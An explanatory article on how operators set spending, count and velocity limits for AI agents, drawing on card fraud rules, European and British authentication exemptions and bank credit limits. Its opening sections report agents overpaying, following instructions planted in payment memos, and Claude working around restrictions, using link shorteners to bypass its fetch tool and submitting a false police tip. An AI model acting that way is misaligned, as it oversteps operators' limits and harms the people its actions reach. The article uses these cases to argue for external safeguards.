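# How to set quantitative spending and action limits for autonomous AI agents

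## What limits on an AI agent are and what they must balance

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a payment card or a company's database. Businesses now let agents pay invoices, refund customers, buy data and edit records. The operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent, usually sets limits, which are rules in the surrounding software that fix how much the agent may spend or change without a human's approval. Passing an action to a human is usually called escalation.

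Limits matter more when humans review an agent's actions less often, because when review is only periodic, a bad payment goes out unless a limit stops it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent only gives advice. At the second, it executes pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and humans decide the exceptions. At the third, a "delegated" agent handles a broad range of transactions within a policy, and humans review its work periodically. At the highest, a fully autonomous agent receives only goals and constraints.

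### Why operators cap agents

The most obvious reason to limit an AI agent is that it can make mistakes. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that set out to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000. Outsiders can also plant commands in a news item or the memo field of a payment, and the model may carry them out because it receives data and instructions through the same channel. Marino and Juels report that an agent named AIxbt sent an attacker $100,000 in cryptocurrency after this type of attack.

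Loops and overuse can also exhaust a budget. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on cooperation between people and agents, contains anecdotes of colleagues who quickly used up research budgets and of one student who used up a whole course's supply of tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for.

An agent may also exceed its authority while pursuing its task. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, according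 to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This is a good reason to enforce a cap in software that the agent cannot alter, because the agent could work around a cap written into its instructions.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) measured error rates directly by giving 12 models the same 80 payment tasks, with simulated sellers and real but tiny payments in a dollar-pegged digital currency. Of the 960 runs, 119 contained a payment or budget error. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Three models made no payment or budget errors. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family, paid all nine. Each model ran each task only once, so the individual scores are rough, but a limit that suits one model can be far too loose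 for another in the same family.

### The kinds of limit

Four kinds of limit can apply to an agent that refunds customers of an online shop. A per-action cap is the largest single refund the agent may make without approval. A cumulative cap is the largest total it may refund over a stated period, or for a stated customer, task or account. A velocity rule is triggered by the number or total value of refunds within a time window. The funds available are the balance of the refund account. The table shows each limit acting alone.

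| Limit | Setting | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action cap | $100 per refund | A $4,000 refund on a $40 order | Fifty wrong refunds of $80 |
| Cumulative cap | $500 per day | The seventh wrong $80 refund of the day | $480 of wrong refunds every day for weeks |
| Velocity rule | Pause after 10 refunds in an hour | A loop that repeats a $5 refund every second | One wrong $90 refund every hour |
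| Funds available | $2,000 in the account | Any loss above $2,000 | A single wrong refund of $2,000 |

The account balance differs from the other three because it does not depend on a permission check. *TrustBound* (2026), a design for authorising agents' payments, states, "An allowance is a cap, not a money transfer". An agent with a $500 daily cap on an account that holds $80,000 could lose the whole $80,000 through one software fault. A prepaid account holding $500 limits the loss to $500, but it can run out on a busy day, and an automatic top-up removes most of the protection.

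A cumulative cap also depends on an accurate running total. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the documentation for a service that lets businesses issue payment cards, warns that a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to enter the total and that later tips and fees can push spending over the limit. The delay hardly matters for a person with a card, but an agent that bought something for $100 every second could in principle spend more than $3,000 under a $500 daily cap before the total caught up. *TrustBound* avoids this problem by claiming a task's allowance in one indivisible step before any work starts. If a task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget, the $300 stays reserved even after the allowance is retired, because the money may already be on its way. The drawback is that some of the budget sits unused.

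The operator must also decide which actions count toward the same total, known as the aggregation boundary. Stripe applies a cardholder's limits across all of that person's cards and carries a card's limits over to its replacement, so a new card does not bring a fresh allowance. The same problem arises when agents delegate. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, an agent that hands work to another gives up part of its own budget, and the two cannot spend the same allowance twice. (An early version accepted negative amounts, so a handover could increase the first agent's allowance.) If the boundary is too narrow, splitting one large action into several small ones gets around the threshold, a tactic long used in banking.

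None of these limits separates good spending from bad within the cap. In one task set by Chen and colleagues, with a budget of $0.024, a seller tried to trick the agent into paying twice for a company filing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and passed, having spent $0.022 in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the repeat charge of $0.001 and failed, although it spent only $0.013 in total.

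### Units other than money

*Concordat* counts tokens, tool calls and dollars, and stops a run when any limited amount runs out. An operator can count deleted rows, sent messages or bookings in the same way. For some harms, a limit on the number of actions is the only kind that works. Fortune reports that in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip cost nothing, so no dollar cap would have stopped it, but a cap of zero on forms sent to outside websites would have.

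The alternative is to give each action a price. If restoring a wrongly deleted row takes $4 of staff time, the operator can charge $4 per deletion to the same budget as refunds. This makes different actions comparable, but it works badly where damage does not grow in proportion to the number of actions. Deleting the only backup, for example, may put the operator out of business. I would not trust any price for an action like that, and a plain limit on the count, often zero, is safer.

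### Average losses and rare ones

To choose a number for any of these limits, the operator needs an estimate of what the limit prevents. The starting point is the expected loss, the average over many periods:

expected loss = probability of failure × exposure × share not recovered

Exposure here means the amount the operator could lose if things went wrong now. An average can hide the case the operator fears most.

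| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure in a month | 50% | 1% |
| Exposure | $400 | $20,000 |
| Share not recovered | 50% | 50% |
| Loss in a month with a failure | $200 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $100 | $100 |
| Total loss over 100 months | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss at the 95th percentile | $200 | $0 |
| Total of the five worst months | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Average of the five worst months (CVaR95) | $200 | $2,000 |
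| Worst single month | $200 | $10,000 |

Tail loss is the loss in the rare worst cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures it as the average loss within the worst few per cent of cases. CVaR95 covers the worst 5%, which here means five months in a hundred. Agent A loses $200 in each of its five worst months. Agent B loses $10,000 in one of its five worst months and nothing in the other four, an average of $2,000. The two agents cost the same in the long run, but B's CVaR95 is ten times A's. B's 95th percentile loss is misleading because it is zero. CVaR95 is an average, so it also understates B's $10,000 month, and a firm that could not survive a loss of that size should also consider that figure.

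A cap of $2,000 a month on both agents would change nothing for A, whose exposure never exceeded $400. B's loss in its bad month would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, its expected loss from $100 to $10, and its CVaR95 from $2,000 to $200. Caps mostly reduce rare, large losses. To reduce losses from frequent small errors like A's, the operator needs a better model, better checks, or a cap so low that it interferes with ordinary refunds.

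### How much can leave before someone notices

A monthly cap still allows the agent to lose the whole amount in the first minute of the month. An allowance that refills gradually spreads the possible loss over time. Network engineers call this a token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and loses any that overflow. Each packet of data uses up tokens in proportion to its size. If there are too few tokens, the packet must wait, or the network drops it or marks it as lower priority. For an agent, the tokens are dollars, and a payment larger than the balance can wait, fail or be referred to a human.

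Call the size of the bucket b, the largest possible burst, and the refill rate r. Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements*, an internet standard, use the same letters. Suppose the agent goes wrong, and the operator needs a time D to notice and stop it. Every dollar that leaves during D was either in the bucket at the start or flowed in afterwards. The bucket held at most b, and at most rD flowed in. Therefore:

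amount that can leave ≤ b + rD

With a burst of $500 and a refill of $50 an hour, a failure that lasts eight hours costs at most $900, and one that lasts a 60-hour weekend costs at most $3,500. An example in the textbook can be used to check the formula, which is the burst plus the refill rate times the elapsed time. A bucket starts with four tokens and gains one every 3 milliseconds, and a packet arrives every millisecond from time zero. Five packets pass, but when the sixth arrives at 5 milliseconds, the bucket holds only two-thirds of a token. The formula gives 4 + 5/3 = 5⅔, which also allows five whole packets.

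The bound requires no estimate of how often the agent fails, which helps when the agent is new and has no record. The operator can also use it to see where effort would help most. In the example, the refill outweighs the burst once D passes ten hours, so having somebody on call at the weekend does more good than a smaller burst would. The drawback is that the bound grows in proportion to the number of agents, so ten agents with separate buckets can together release 10(b + rD). According to the textbook, a network needs the full combined burst only when all the senders peak at the same instant. Agents are more likely to do this, since those built on similar models may behave alike, as Mao and colleagues point out, and one planted instruction can reach all ten.

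Shenker and Wroclawski also use a minimum size, which is worth borrowing. Any smaller packet counts as if it were that size. If every refund counts as at least $5, the $900 maximum above also allows at most 180 refunds, so one limit covers both the total value and the number of refunds.

### The midnight problem

Many products reset the total at a fixed hour instead. Stripe's date-based limits start at midnight UTC, and a new card with no other setting gets a limit of $500 a day. An agent could spend $500 at 23:58 and another $500 at 00:02, for a total of $1,000 in four minutes, without breaking the rule. In New York this would happen in the early evening, around the time the people who might notice have gone home. API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances* describes the same flaw in software that limits web requests, where up to twice the limit can pass in a short span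 across two windows.

A sliding window removes the flaw by continuously recounting the last 24 hours. This takes more bookkeeping. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes an approximation that needs less, using the previous window's count to estimate the current rate. A sliding window can also admit less than its limit. In a test by API7, one set to 500 requests per second admitted only about 445. A refilling allowance with a burst of $500 and a refill of $500 a day falls between the two kinds of window. By the formula above, it can allow $1,000 over a full day, but only about $501 in the four minutes around midnight.

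### What a tight limit costs

Every cap blocks or delays some legitimate work, and for a reasonably good agent most of what it blocks is legitimate. Mao and colleagues describe this trade-off for agents' wallets, where loose policies permit large unauthorised transactions and strict ones impede the agent's proper work. A limit can also create waste. *Teaming Up with AI* calls usage limits a quick but naïve fix, because an agent that hits one halfway has spent its tokens on an unfinished task. The waste can be worse with purchases, for example when an agent has paid for a flight and the cap then blocks the hotel.

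A cap of zero is the safest, but an agent with that cap can only give advice. The operator wants the cap that minimizes the sum of losses and the cost of blocked and delayed work. Suppose that lowering the shop's refund cap from $100 to $50 sends 90 more legitimate refunds a month to staff, at $6 of working time each, for a total of $540. If the lower cap prevents $200 of wrong refunds in an average month, it is safer but leaves the shop $340 a month worse off, unless it also prevents a rare loss that the shop could not absorb.

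## Card payment limits and velocity rules tied to measured fraud

The bank that issues a payment card has to approve or refuse each payment without knowing for certain who is using the card. *Railgun* (2021), a paper on the software behind these decisions, gives a target response time of under 250 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests. No human can review a payment that fast, so issuers rely on fixed rules and statistical models, both of which use running counts of the card's recent activity.

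### How velocity rules work

Card frauds tend to come in bursts of several payments within a short time, according to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020). The gap between one payment and the next is therefore a useful warning sign even alone. A velocity rule checks whether the count or sum of payments linked to an identifier exceeds a threshold within a time window. For example, a rule might refuse a card's seventh payment within an hour.

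Issuers need short time windows to catch a thief who empties a card in twenty minutes, and long ones that can catch a thief who makes one modest purchase a day. *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) lists eleven windows, from 15 minutes to 90 days. A count and a sum over each window give 22 figures for a card number alone.

The choice of identifier matters just as much. If someone uses fifty stolen card numbers once each from the same laptop, a rule that counts payments per card never triggers, but a count per device reaches fifty. Other rules use data from the seller's side. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) combines the number and value of a cardholder's payments over 24 hours with the same figures for the shop's payment terminal, which can expose a terminal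 charging many stolen cards. Issuers use several identifiers at once because a thief can usually stay under the limit for any single one.

Some systems save computing power by moving the window forward in fixed steps, but this can also leave a gap. Suppose a one-hour window moves every ten minutes, and a thief makes payments from 12:05 to 13:04. The window from 12:00 to 13:00 misses the last four minutes, and the window from 12:10 to 13:10 misses the first five, so neither contains the whole burst. *Railgun* warns that sophisticated fraudsters look for such timings. One alternative, used by Stotsky (2025) in *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud*, is a moving window in which older payments count for less and less. The method combines the payment rate with the type of merchant, the time of day and other factors in a risk score meant to detect the start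 of an attack. Stotsky developed it on about 24.4 million transactions from an IBM database.

Most research on these totals follows a 2008 paper by Whitrow and colleagues, who used real card data to test whether totals per account detect fraud better than single transactions do. Totals helped in many cases but not all, and the length of the window made a large difference, so an issuer has to test its windows on its own data.

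### Choosing the threshold

Like an agent's cap, a velocity rule stops mostly legitimate activity, because fraud is rare. British card issuers and other payment firms lose about 6p to unauthorised fraud for every £100 spent. When a rule refuses an honest payment, which the industry calls a false decline, the issuer loses its fee, the shop may lose the sale, and the customer may use another card next time. Fraud figures don't include these losses, so it is easy to set the threshold too tight.

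The table shows the trade-off for an imaginary issuer with a million payments a month, of which 600 are fraudulent. The average fraud is £40, and each false decline costs the issuer £2.

| Payments allowed per hour | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused | Fraud prevented | Cost of false declines | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 200 | £4,000 | £400 | £3,600 |
| 6 | 300 | 1,500 | £12,000 | £3,000 | £9,000 |
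| 4 | 400 | 6,000 | £16,000 | £12,000 | £4,000 |
| 3 | 450 | 20,000 | £18,000 | £40,000 | −£22,000 |

A limit of six is the best setting, although it declines five honest payments for every fraud it stops. Tightening it to four prevents another £4,000 of fraud but adds £9,000 of false declines. A limit of four still saves more than it costs overall, so an issuer that looked only at the total could choose it by mistake. The issuer should tighten the limit only while each further step saves more than it costs.

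Choosing the limit does not require a precise figure for the cost of a false decline, because six payments an hour remains the best of these four settings at any cost between about 90p and £6. But if the rule asks for a PIN instead of refusing the payment, and the delay costs only 10p, three payments an hour becomes the best setting, assuming the thief does not know the PIN. The threshold can be tighter when each check costs less. Each escalation by the refund agent in the previous section cost $6 of staff time, so its threshold has to be much looser than a card's.

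To fill in a table like this, the issuer must know which past payments were fraudulent, and finding out takes time. The 2019 paper on cardholders and terminals left a seven-day gap between its training and test data because investigators need about a week to verify alerts. A velocity rule can react to a burst of payments immediately, but the issuer won't know for some days whether the rule reacted correctly.

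### When European payments can skip the PIN

European law requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they hold (such as a card or phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lists the exceptions, three of which combine limits in ways that an agent's operator could copy. "Provider" means a bank or other payment firm.

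| Type of payment | Largest single payment | Further limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop (Article 11) | €50 | A running total of €150, or five payments in a row |
| Low-value, online (Article 16) | €30 | A running total of €100, or five payments in a row |
| Online card payment judged low-risk (Article 18) | €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | None |

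The amounts are lower online because the payer is not physically present, which the European Commission considers slightly riskier. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that nearly 90% of payment fraud in Australia involves payments made without presenting the card.

The provider can choose between the running total and the count. Someone buying €2 coffees has to enter a PIN for the sixth under the count, after spending only €10, but could buy 75 under the running total. The count is the looser limit for a thief who always spends the €50 maximum, since five payments come to €250. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the chapter that contains these articles, applies the contactless total only to "previous" payments, so after three payments of €50 a fourth still seems to be allowed, bringing the thief's total to €200.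 An operator who writes a cumulative cap should state whether the current action counts.

The contactless allowance resets only when someone enters the PIN, whereas a daily limit resets every day. The refill rate r in the formula b + rD from the previous section is therefore zero, so the maximum loss on a stolen card is the same whether the owner notices in an hour or a month.

### A cap that depends on the fraud rate

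Article 18 instead lets a provider skip authentication for larger online payments if its measured fraud rate is low enough, and the cap on payment size is higher for providers with lower rates. The European Commission set separate maximum rates for cards and for credit transfers, which move money directly from one bank account to another. For a provider exactly at the maximum rate, the average fraud on a payment as large as the cap is the cap multiplied by that rate, assuming fraud takes the same share of large and small payments.

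| Cap | Permitted fraud rate, cards | Cap × rate | Permitted fraud rate, transfers | Cap × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

For cards, the first two steps allow almost the same loss per payment, 13 and 15 cents. The cap rises two and a half times and the permitted fraud rate falls by a little more than half, so a provider can handle larger payments if its fraud rate falls roughly in proportion. The top step is stricter. With a €500 cap, a fraud rate of 0.026% would keep the loss at 13 cents, but the limit is 0.01%. This makes sense if the aim is to limit rare large losses as well as the average, because each fraud at the top step can cost €500.

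Even a provider with a good record may exempt a payment only if it checks the payment in real time and finds none of six warning signs: abnormal spending, unusual information about the device, malware, a known pattern of fraud, an abnormal payer location and a high-risk payee location.

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, both measured over 90 days. Fraud counts in full even if the provider later recovers the money. This is equivalent to setting the unrecovered share in the expected-loss formula to 100%, which is cautious.

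The choice of denominator is less cautious, because it includes payments that customers authenticated. Suppose that 90% of a provider's online card payments by value are authenticated and lose 0.02% to fraud, while the other 10% are exempt and lose 0.4%. The overall rate is 0.058%, low enough for the €250 cap. Yet an exempt payment of €250 loses an average of €1, nearly seven times the 15 cents in the table. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator can find the problem, but the cap depends on the overall rate. An operator who combines an agent's reviewed and unreviewed actions in one error rate would make the same mistake, and could lower the rate just by reviewing more of the easy cases.

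A provider that exceeds a permitted fraud rate must immediately report it to the authorities and explain how it will lower the rate. It loses the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above the rate, and only for the affected step. For example, a provider whose card fraud rate stayed at 0.03% for two quarters would lose the €500 cap but could keep the €250 one. To regain the higher cap, it must have one quarter at or below the permitted rate and send the authorities evidence.

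This is an adaptive limit, which rises or falls with measured losses, whereas the €50 contactless cap is a static limit, which stays the same until somebody decides to change it. Two quarters of excess fraud can pass before the adaptive cap falls. This delay avoids punishing a provider for one unlucky quarter, but it would be far too long for a malfunctioning agent, so the real-time checks have to handle sudden problems. The fraud rate is also measured across the whole provider, so a customer with a clean history does not earn a higher cap under this rule, unlike a credit card holder whose bank raises the limit for good repayment.

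### Britain replaces its fixed contactless cap

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU but raised the contactless amounts. According to *Which banks will allow you to control your contactless card limit* (2021), an article by the consumer organisation Which?, the single-payment cap rose from £45 to £100 in October 2021, and the cap on the running total rose from £130 to £300. The single-payment cap was £10 when contactless cards arrived in 2007. The article also cites 2016 Which? research that found some banks failed to enforce the limit.

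On 19 March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) removed the £100 contactless cap, the £300 total and the alternative limit of five payments. Under the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), a provider can skip authentication for any contactless payment that it identifies as "posing a low level of risk". The FCA's announcement, *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, describes this as freedom for firms "with strong fraud controls", but the new article sets no maximum fraud rate. An earlier FCA discussion paper, *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), had proposed an exemption modelled on Article 18, with reference fraud rates that providers would have to meet. Several respondents wanted no reference rate, or only a "soft" one, so that small firms and new entrants could also use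 the exemption.

The provider therefore judges the risk itself. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, the FCA's guidance lets providers base this judgement on the payment's value, or on the running total or number of payments since the last authentication, so a provider can keep the old limits. It should also monitor its contactless fraud rate, because a significant rise could mean that it is exempting payments that are not low-risk.

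The FCA's formal consultation, *CP25/24* (2025), supports the change by citing an estimate by the trade body UK Finance that contactless fraud costs about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. On the European scale for online card payments, a rate of 0.013% would qualify for a cap of €250 and narrowly miss €500. But the 1.3p comes from payments of £100 or less, so the low rate is partly a result of the cap and is not a reliable guide to fraud under a looser one. FCA figures on the size of frauds show that most in-person card fraud involves payments above £100. Payments by phone wallet, which have no such cap, also suffer more fraud than contactless cards.

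The FCA also modelled looser limits, in which every provider raised its cap on a single payment to £150 and its cap on the running total to £450. If thieves and banks reacted as they did to the 2021 increase, fraud could rise by up to £31.3 million a year over three years, which the FCA calls a 131% increase on the current rate. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the FCA's own discussion paper, which reports £41.5 million of contactless fraud in 2023, since £31.3 million is about 75% of that. The FCA considered the scenario very unlikely, partly because phone wallets have spread since 2021 and partly because providers would have to repay the victims. A higher cap would bring little benefit, however, because 82% of contactless payments are below £25 and more than 90% are below £50.

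The running total probably deserved more attention than it received. It matters more to the owner of a stolen card than the single cap does, because it determines how much a thief can take before needing a PIN. The total has always been about three times the cap (€150 to €50, £130 to £45 and £300 to £100), but the discussion paper raised the possibility of a £2,000 total with a £200 cap, which is ten times the cap.

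The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025), which announced the final decision, reports that 84% of public respondents opposed the plan, many because they feared more fraud or wanted to choose their own limits. These respondents were self-selected, but a representative survey for UK Finance found similar views, with 76% favouring a cap of £100 or lower. In the earlier discussion, 56% of industry respondents also preferred no change. UK Finance argued that a higher cap would bring little economic benefit and could encourage card theft.

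The FCA replied that most objections assumed firms would raise their limits, which it did not expect in the short term. It delayed the change by three months and strengthened its guidance on vulnerable customers and personal limits. Most large high-street banks already let customers adjust their own limit, but industry feedback suggests that fewer than 1% of customers with this option use it. Since so few people change the default, even though many respondents asked for the choice, an agent's default cap will probably stay in place permanently.

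The prediction has been right so far. Which? asked 13 card providers, including Barclays, HSBC, Monzo and American Express, and all said they had no immediate plans to raise or remove the limit. City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers* reports that UK Finance attributed this to a lack of widespread customer demand. Changing the limit also costs money, since many shop terminals automatically decline contactless payments above £100. The reform has therefore produced no evidence yet on whether firms choose better limits than a regulator.

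### Earning a cap for an agent

An operator can model an agent's cap on the European scale. The shop could let its refund agent issue refunds of up to $100 while wrong refunds stay below a stated share of the total, raise the cap to $250 if the share halves, and lower it again after a bad quarter. Publishing these steps in advance makes it harder to talk the operator into raising the cap after a few good weeks.

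Loss rates are harder to use for an agent that handles little money, because one mistake can change the rate sharply. Britain had 149 million contactless cards at the end of 2023, so one more fraud makes no visible difference to the rate. Suppose the agent refunds $20,000 in a quarter, including one wrong refund of $80. Its loss rate is 0.4%, about three times the highest rate the European scale permits for cards. Without that mistake, its rate would have been zero and it would have qualified for the top step. To make one $80 mistake and stay within 0.13%, it would need about $62,000 of refunds in the quarter, and to stay within 0.01% it would need $800,000. A small operator therefore needs looser steps or a longer measuring period. During a longer period, however, the operator may replace the underlying model, and the old model's record provides little evidence about the new one.

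The contactless running total suits a small operator better because, like the token bucket, it requires no record of past failures. The shop could allow the agent $300 of refunds and renew the allowance only after an employee has checked them, so an undetected fault could cost at most $300. An employee would have to do one review for every $300 of refunds, which might be acceptable for a small shop but not for a large one.

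Another difference is who bears the losses. British providers generally have to repay customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank loses money if it sets its contactless cap too high. The FCA relied on this incentive when it gave up the fixed cap. A shop whose agent issues refunds from the shop's own money has the same incentive, but a software company that sets the default cap for its clients' agents does not if its contract leaves the losses with the clients.

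Reimbursement also makes card fraud easier to measure, because victims have a reason to report it. A customer who receives $80 too much from a refund agent has no such reason, so the mistake may never enter the shop's figures. The agent's recorded loss rate could therefore be low only because nobody complained. Before the shop raises a cap based on that rate, an employee should check a random sample of the refunds that seemed to go well.

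## How banks set and raise credit card limits

Banks also lose money when their own customers spend on a card and fail to repay. A velocity rule does little to prevent this, because the spending often looks normal. The main protection is the credit limit, the most a customer may owe on the card at any time. Banks set it according to the customer's credit score and often raise it for people who use the card well. Credit limits are therefore a useful model for an operator who wants an agent to earn a higher cap through its own record.

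### Exposure is more than today's balance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Its *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the expected loss as:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

This is the expected-loss formula from the first section in banking terms. The probability of default covers one year, and loss given default is the share of the debt the bank doesn't recover. Exposure at default is what the borrower will owe at default, which the committee defines as the amount already drawn plus likely future drawdowns. This is usually more than today's balance, because people running out of money tend to use their remaining credit before they stop paying.

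Suppose a customer owes $1,000 and has a 3% probability of default. Before defaulting, the customer would draw 60% of the unused credit, and the bank would then lose 85% of the debt.

| | Limit of $5,000 | Limit of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused credit today | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Drawn before default (60%) | $2,400 | $5,400 |
| Exposure at default | $3,400 | $6,400 |
| Expected loss | $86.70 | $163.20 |
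| Expected loss if the customer draws the whole limit | $127.50 | $255.00 |

Doubling the limit adds $76.50 to the expected loss, even before the customer spends any more. A bank that used today's balance as the exposure would miss this increase, because it would calculate an expected loss of $25.50 at either limit.

If an attacker could hijack an agent, the operator should assume that the attacker will use the whole limit. A struggling borrower may leave some credit unused, but an attacker has no reason to. If a refund agent normally pays out $1,000 of a $5,000 monthly allowance, the operator could still lose $5,000 at the start of the month.

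Banks treat expected losses as a running cost, which they cover through interest rates and provisions (money set aside for bad debts). Losses in a bad year can be much larger, and banks need capital to absorb the excess. The Basel Committee sets the amount so that losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average. It chose such a strict standard partly because banks may make mistakes in their own estimates. For credit cards, the calculation compares the ordinary probability of default (PD) with a stressed one:

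capital = loss given default × (stressed PD − PD) × exposure at default

stressed PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how strongly borrowers' finances depend on the economy. The committee uses an R of only 0.04 for credit cards, since customers mostly default for personal reasons. With a PD of 3%, the stressed PD is 9.9%, so the bank needs about $199 of capital for the $5,000 limit and $374 for the $10,000 limit. Shareholders expect a return on this capital, even though the bank doesn't lose it in an ordinary year. If they want 10%, the higher limit costs the bank roughly another $17.50 a year.

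### Where another dollar stops paying

A higher limit also brings in revenue, mostly from interest. As with a velocity rule, the best setting is the one where the next increase would cost more than it brings in. In the example, each extra $1,000 of limit adds $15.30 of expected loss and about $3.50 of capital costs, or about $18.80 in total. Suppose raising the limit from $5,000 to $6,000 brings in $30 a year after funding costs, and the next three $1,000 increases bring in $24, $19 and $15, because the customer uses less of each increase. The best limit is then $8,000, since going to $9,000 would lose the bank about $3.80.

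This calculation assumes that a higher limit doesn't make the customer more likely to default. In *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption on 8.5 million new cards from the eight largest US banks. Banks sometimes set limits in steps. For example, applicants with a credit score of 714 received an average limit of about $2,900, while those with 715 received about $5,600. People on either side of such a step are almost identical in other ways, so any difference in their later behaviour should come from the limit. They found 743 of these steps, with an average increase of $1,472.

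| Credit score | Average limit | Extra debt on all cards after a year, per extra $1 of limit | Change in serious late payment within four years, per extra $1,000 | Bank's profit over four years from an extra $1 of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 or below | $2,561 | 59¢ | +1.16 points | 0.2¢ |
| 661–700 | $4,324 | 46¢ | +0.80 points | −3.3¢ |
| 701–740 | $4,830 | 32¢ | +0.74 points | −2.9¢ |
| Above 740 | $6,941 | About zero | About zero | −0.4¢ |

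Among people with the lowest scores, 14.5% fell at least 90 days behind within four years, so an increase of 1.16 percentage points makes this about 8% more likely. If the same 8% increase applied to the customer in the example, raising the limit from $5,000 to $6,000 would raise the probability of default from 3% to 3.24%. The expected loss would then rise by $23.46 instead of $15.30, because the higher probability applies to the whole debt, not only the new part.

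The profits in the last column are all close to zero, so the banks had set their limits near the point where more credit would stop adding profit. Average profits would have been a poor guide to setting those limits. Cards held by people with the lowest credit scores earned the most on average, $365 each over four years compared with $75 for those with the highest. But another dollar of credit for the lowest group earned almost nothing, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if limits had risen by $1,000, the next dollar would have lost nearly 7 cents. A shop could make the same mistake by raising its refund agent's cap because the agent saves a lot of money overall, when those savings may come from $20 refunds that a higher cap doesn't affect.

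### What people do with a higher limit

Gross and Souleles (2002), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, followed a set of US credit card accounts over time and found that debt rose immediately after a limit increase. On average, it rose by 10 to 14 cents for each extra dollar of limit. People near their limit reacted most, but even those well below it borrowed significantly more.

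Banks choose whose limits to raise, so they may pick customers who were about to borrow more anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Aydin ran at a large Turkish bank. The bank raised limits for a random selection of the customers it had already approved for an increase. Within three months, borrowing rose by 11% of the extra credit, which is close to the American figure. The average for new American cards was higher, at 28%, probably because people who have just applied for a card want to borrow.

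A cap that an agent rarely reaches might also affect its spending, for example if the agent can see its remaining budget. An operator can test this more easily than a bank can, by giving copies of the same agent different caps and comparing their spending on the same tasks.

### Starting low and raising with good conduct

A bank knows little about a new customer, and a low starting limit is a cheap way to learn more. Suppose it takes on 1,000 people, of whom 50 will spend up to their limit and default within six months. If the bank loses 85% of what those 50 owe, they cost it $212,500 with limits of $5,000, but only $21,250 with limits of $500. After six months, the bank can raise everyone else's limit to $5,000. If each of the 950 good customers would have brought in an extra $10 a month at the higher limit, the delay costs $57,000. Starting low leaves the bank about $134,000 better off.

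Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues worked with data from a Latin American app that gives small limits to many people and then raises them aggressively for its most valuable customers. They note that banks have no standard method for deciding on increases. Researchers often use a Markov decision process, which sorts customers into states, estimates how likely they are to move from one state to another, and finds the action in each state that earns the most over time. Thomas and So (2011) use a score based on the customer's recent behaviour as the state and the credit limit as the action. In some of their models, the next score depends only on the current one. Others also use the previous score, so they can distinguish a customer whose score has just fallen to 650 from one whose score has just risen to it. The direction of change matters for an agent too, since a 1% error rate is more worrying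 if it was 0.2% last month.

In *Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* (2003), Trench and colleagues describe a system they built for Bank One, an American bank. It chose each cardholder's interest rate and credit limit based on the account's purchases, payments, profitability and risk of late payment. In tests lasting more than a year, it outperformed the bank's existing method. The developers projected that it could add over $75 million a year to profits.

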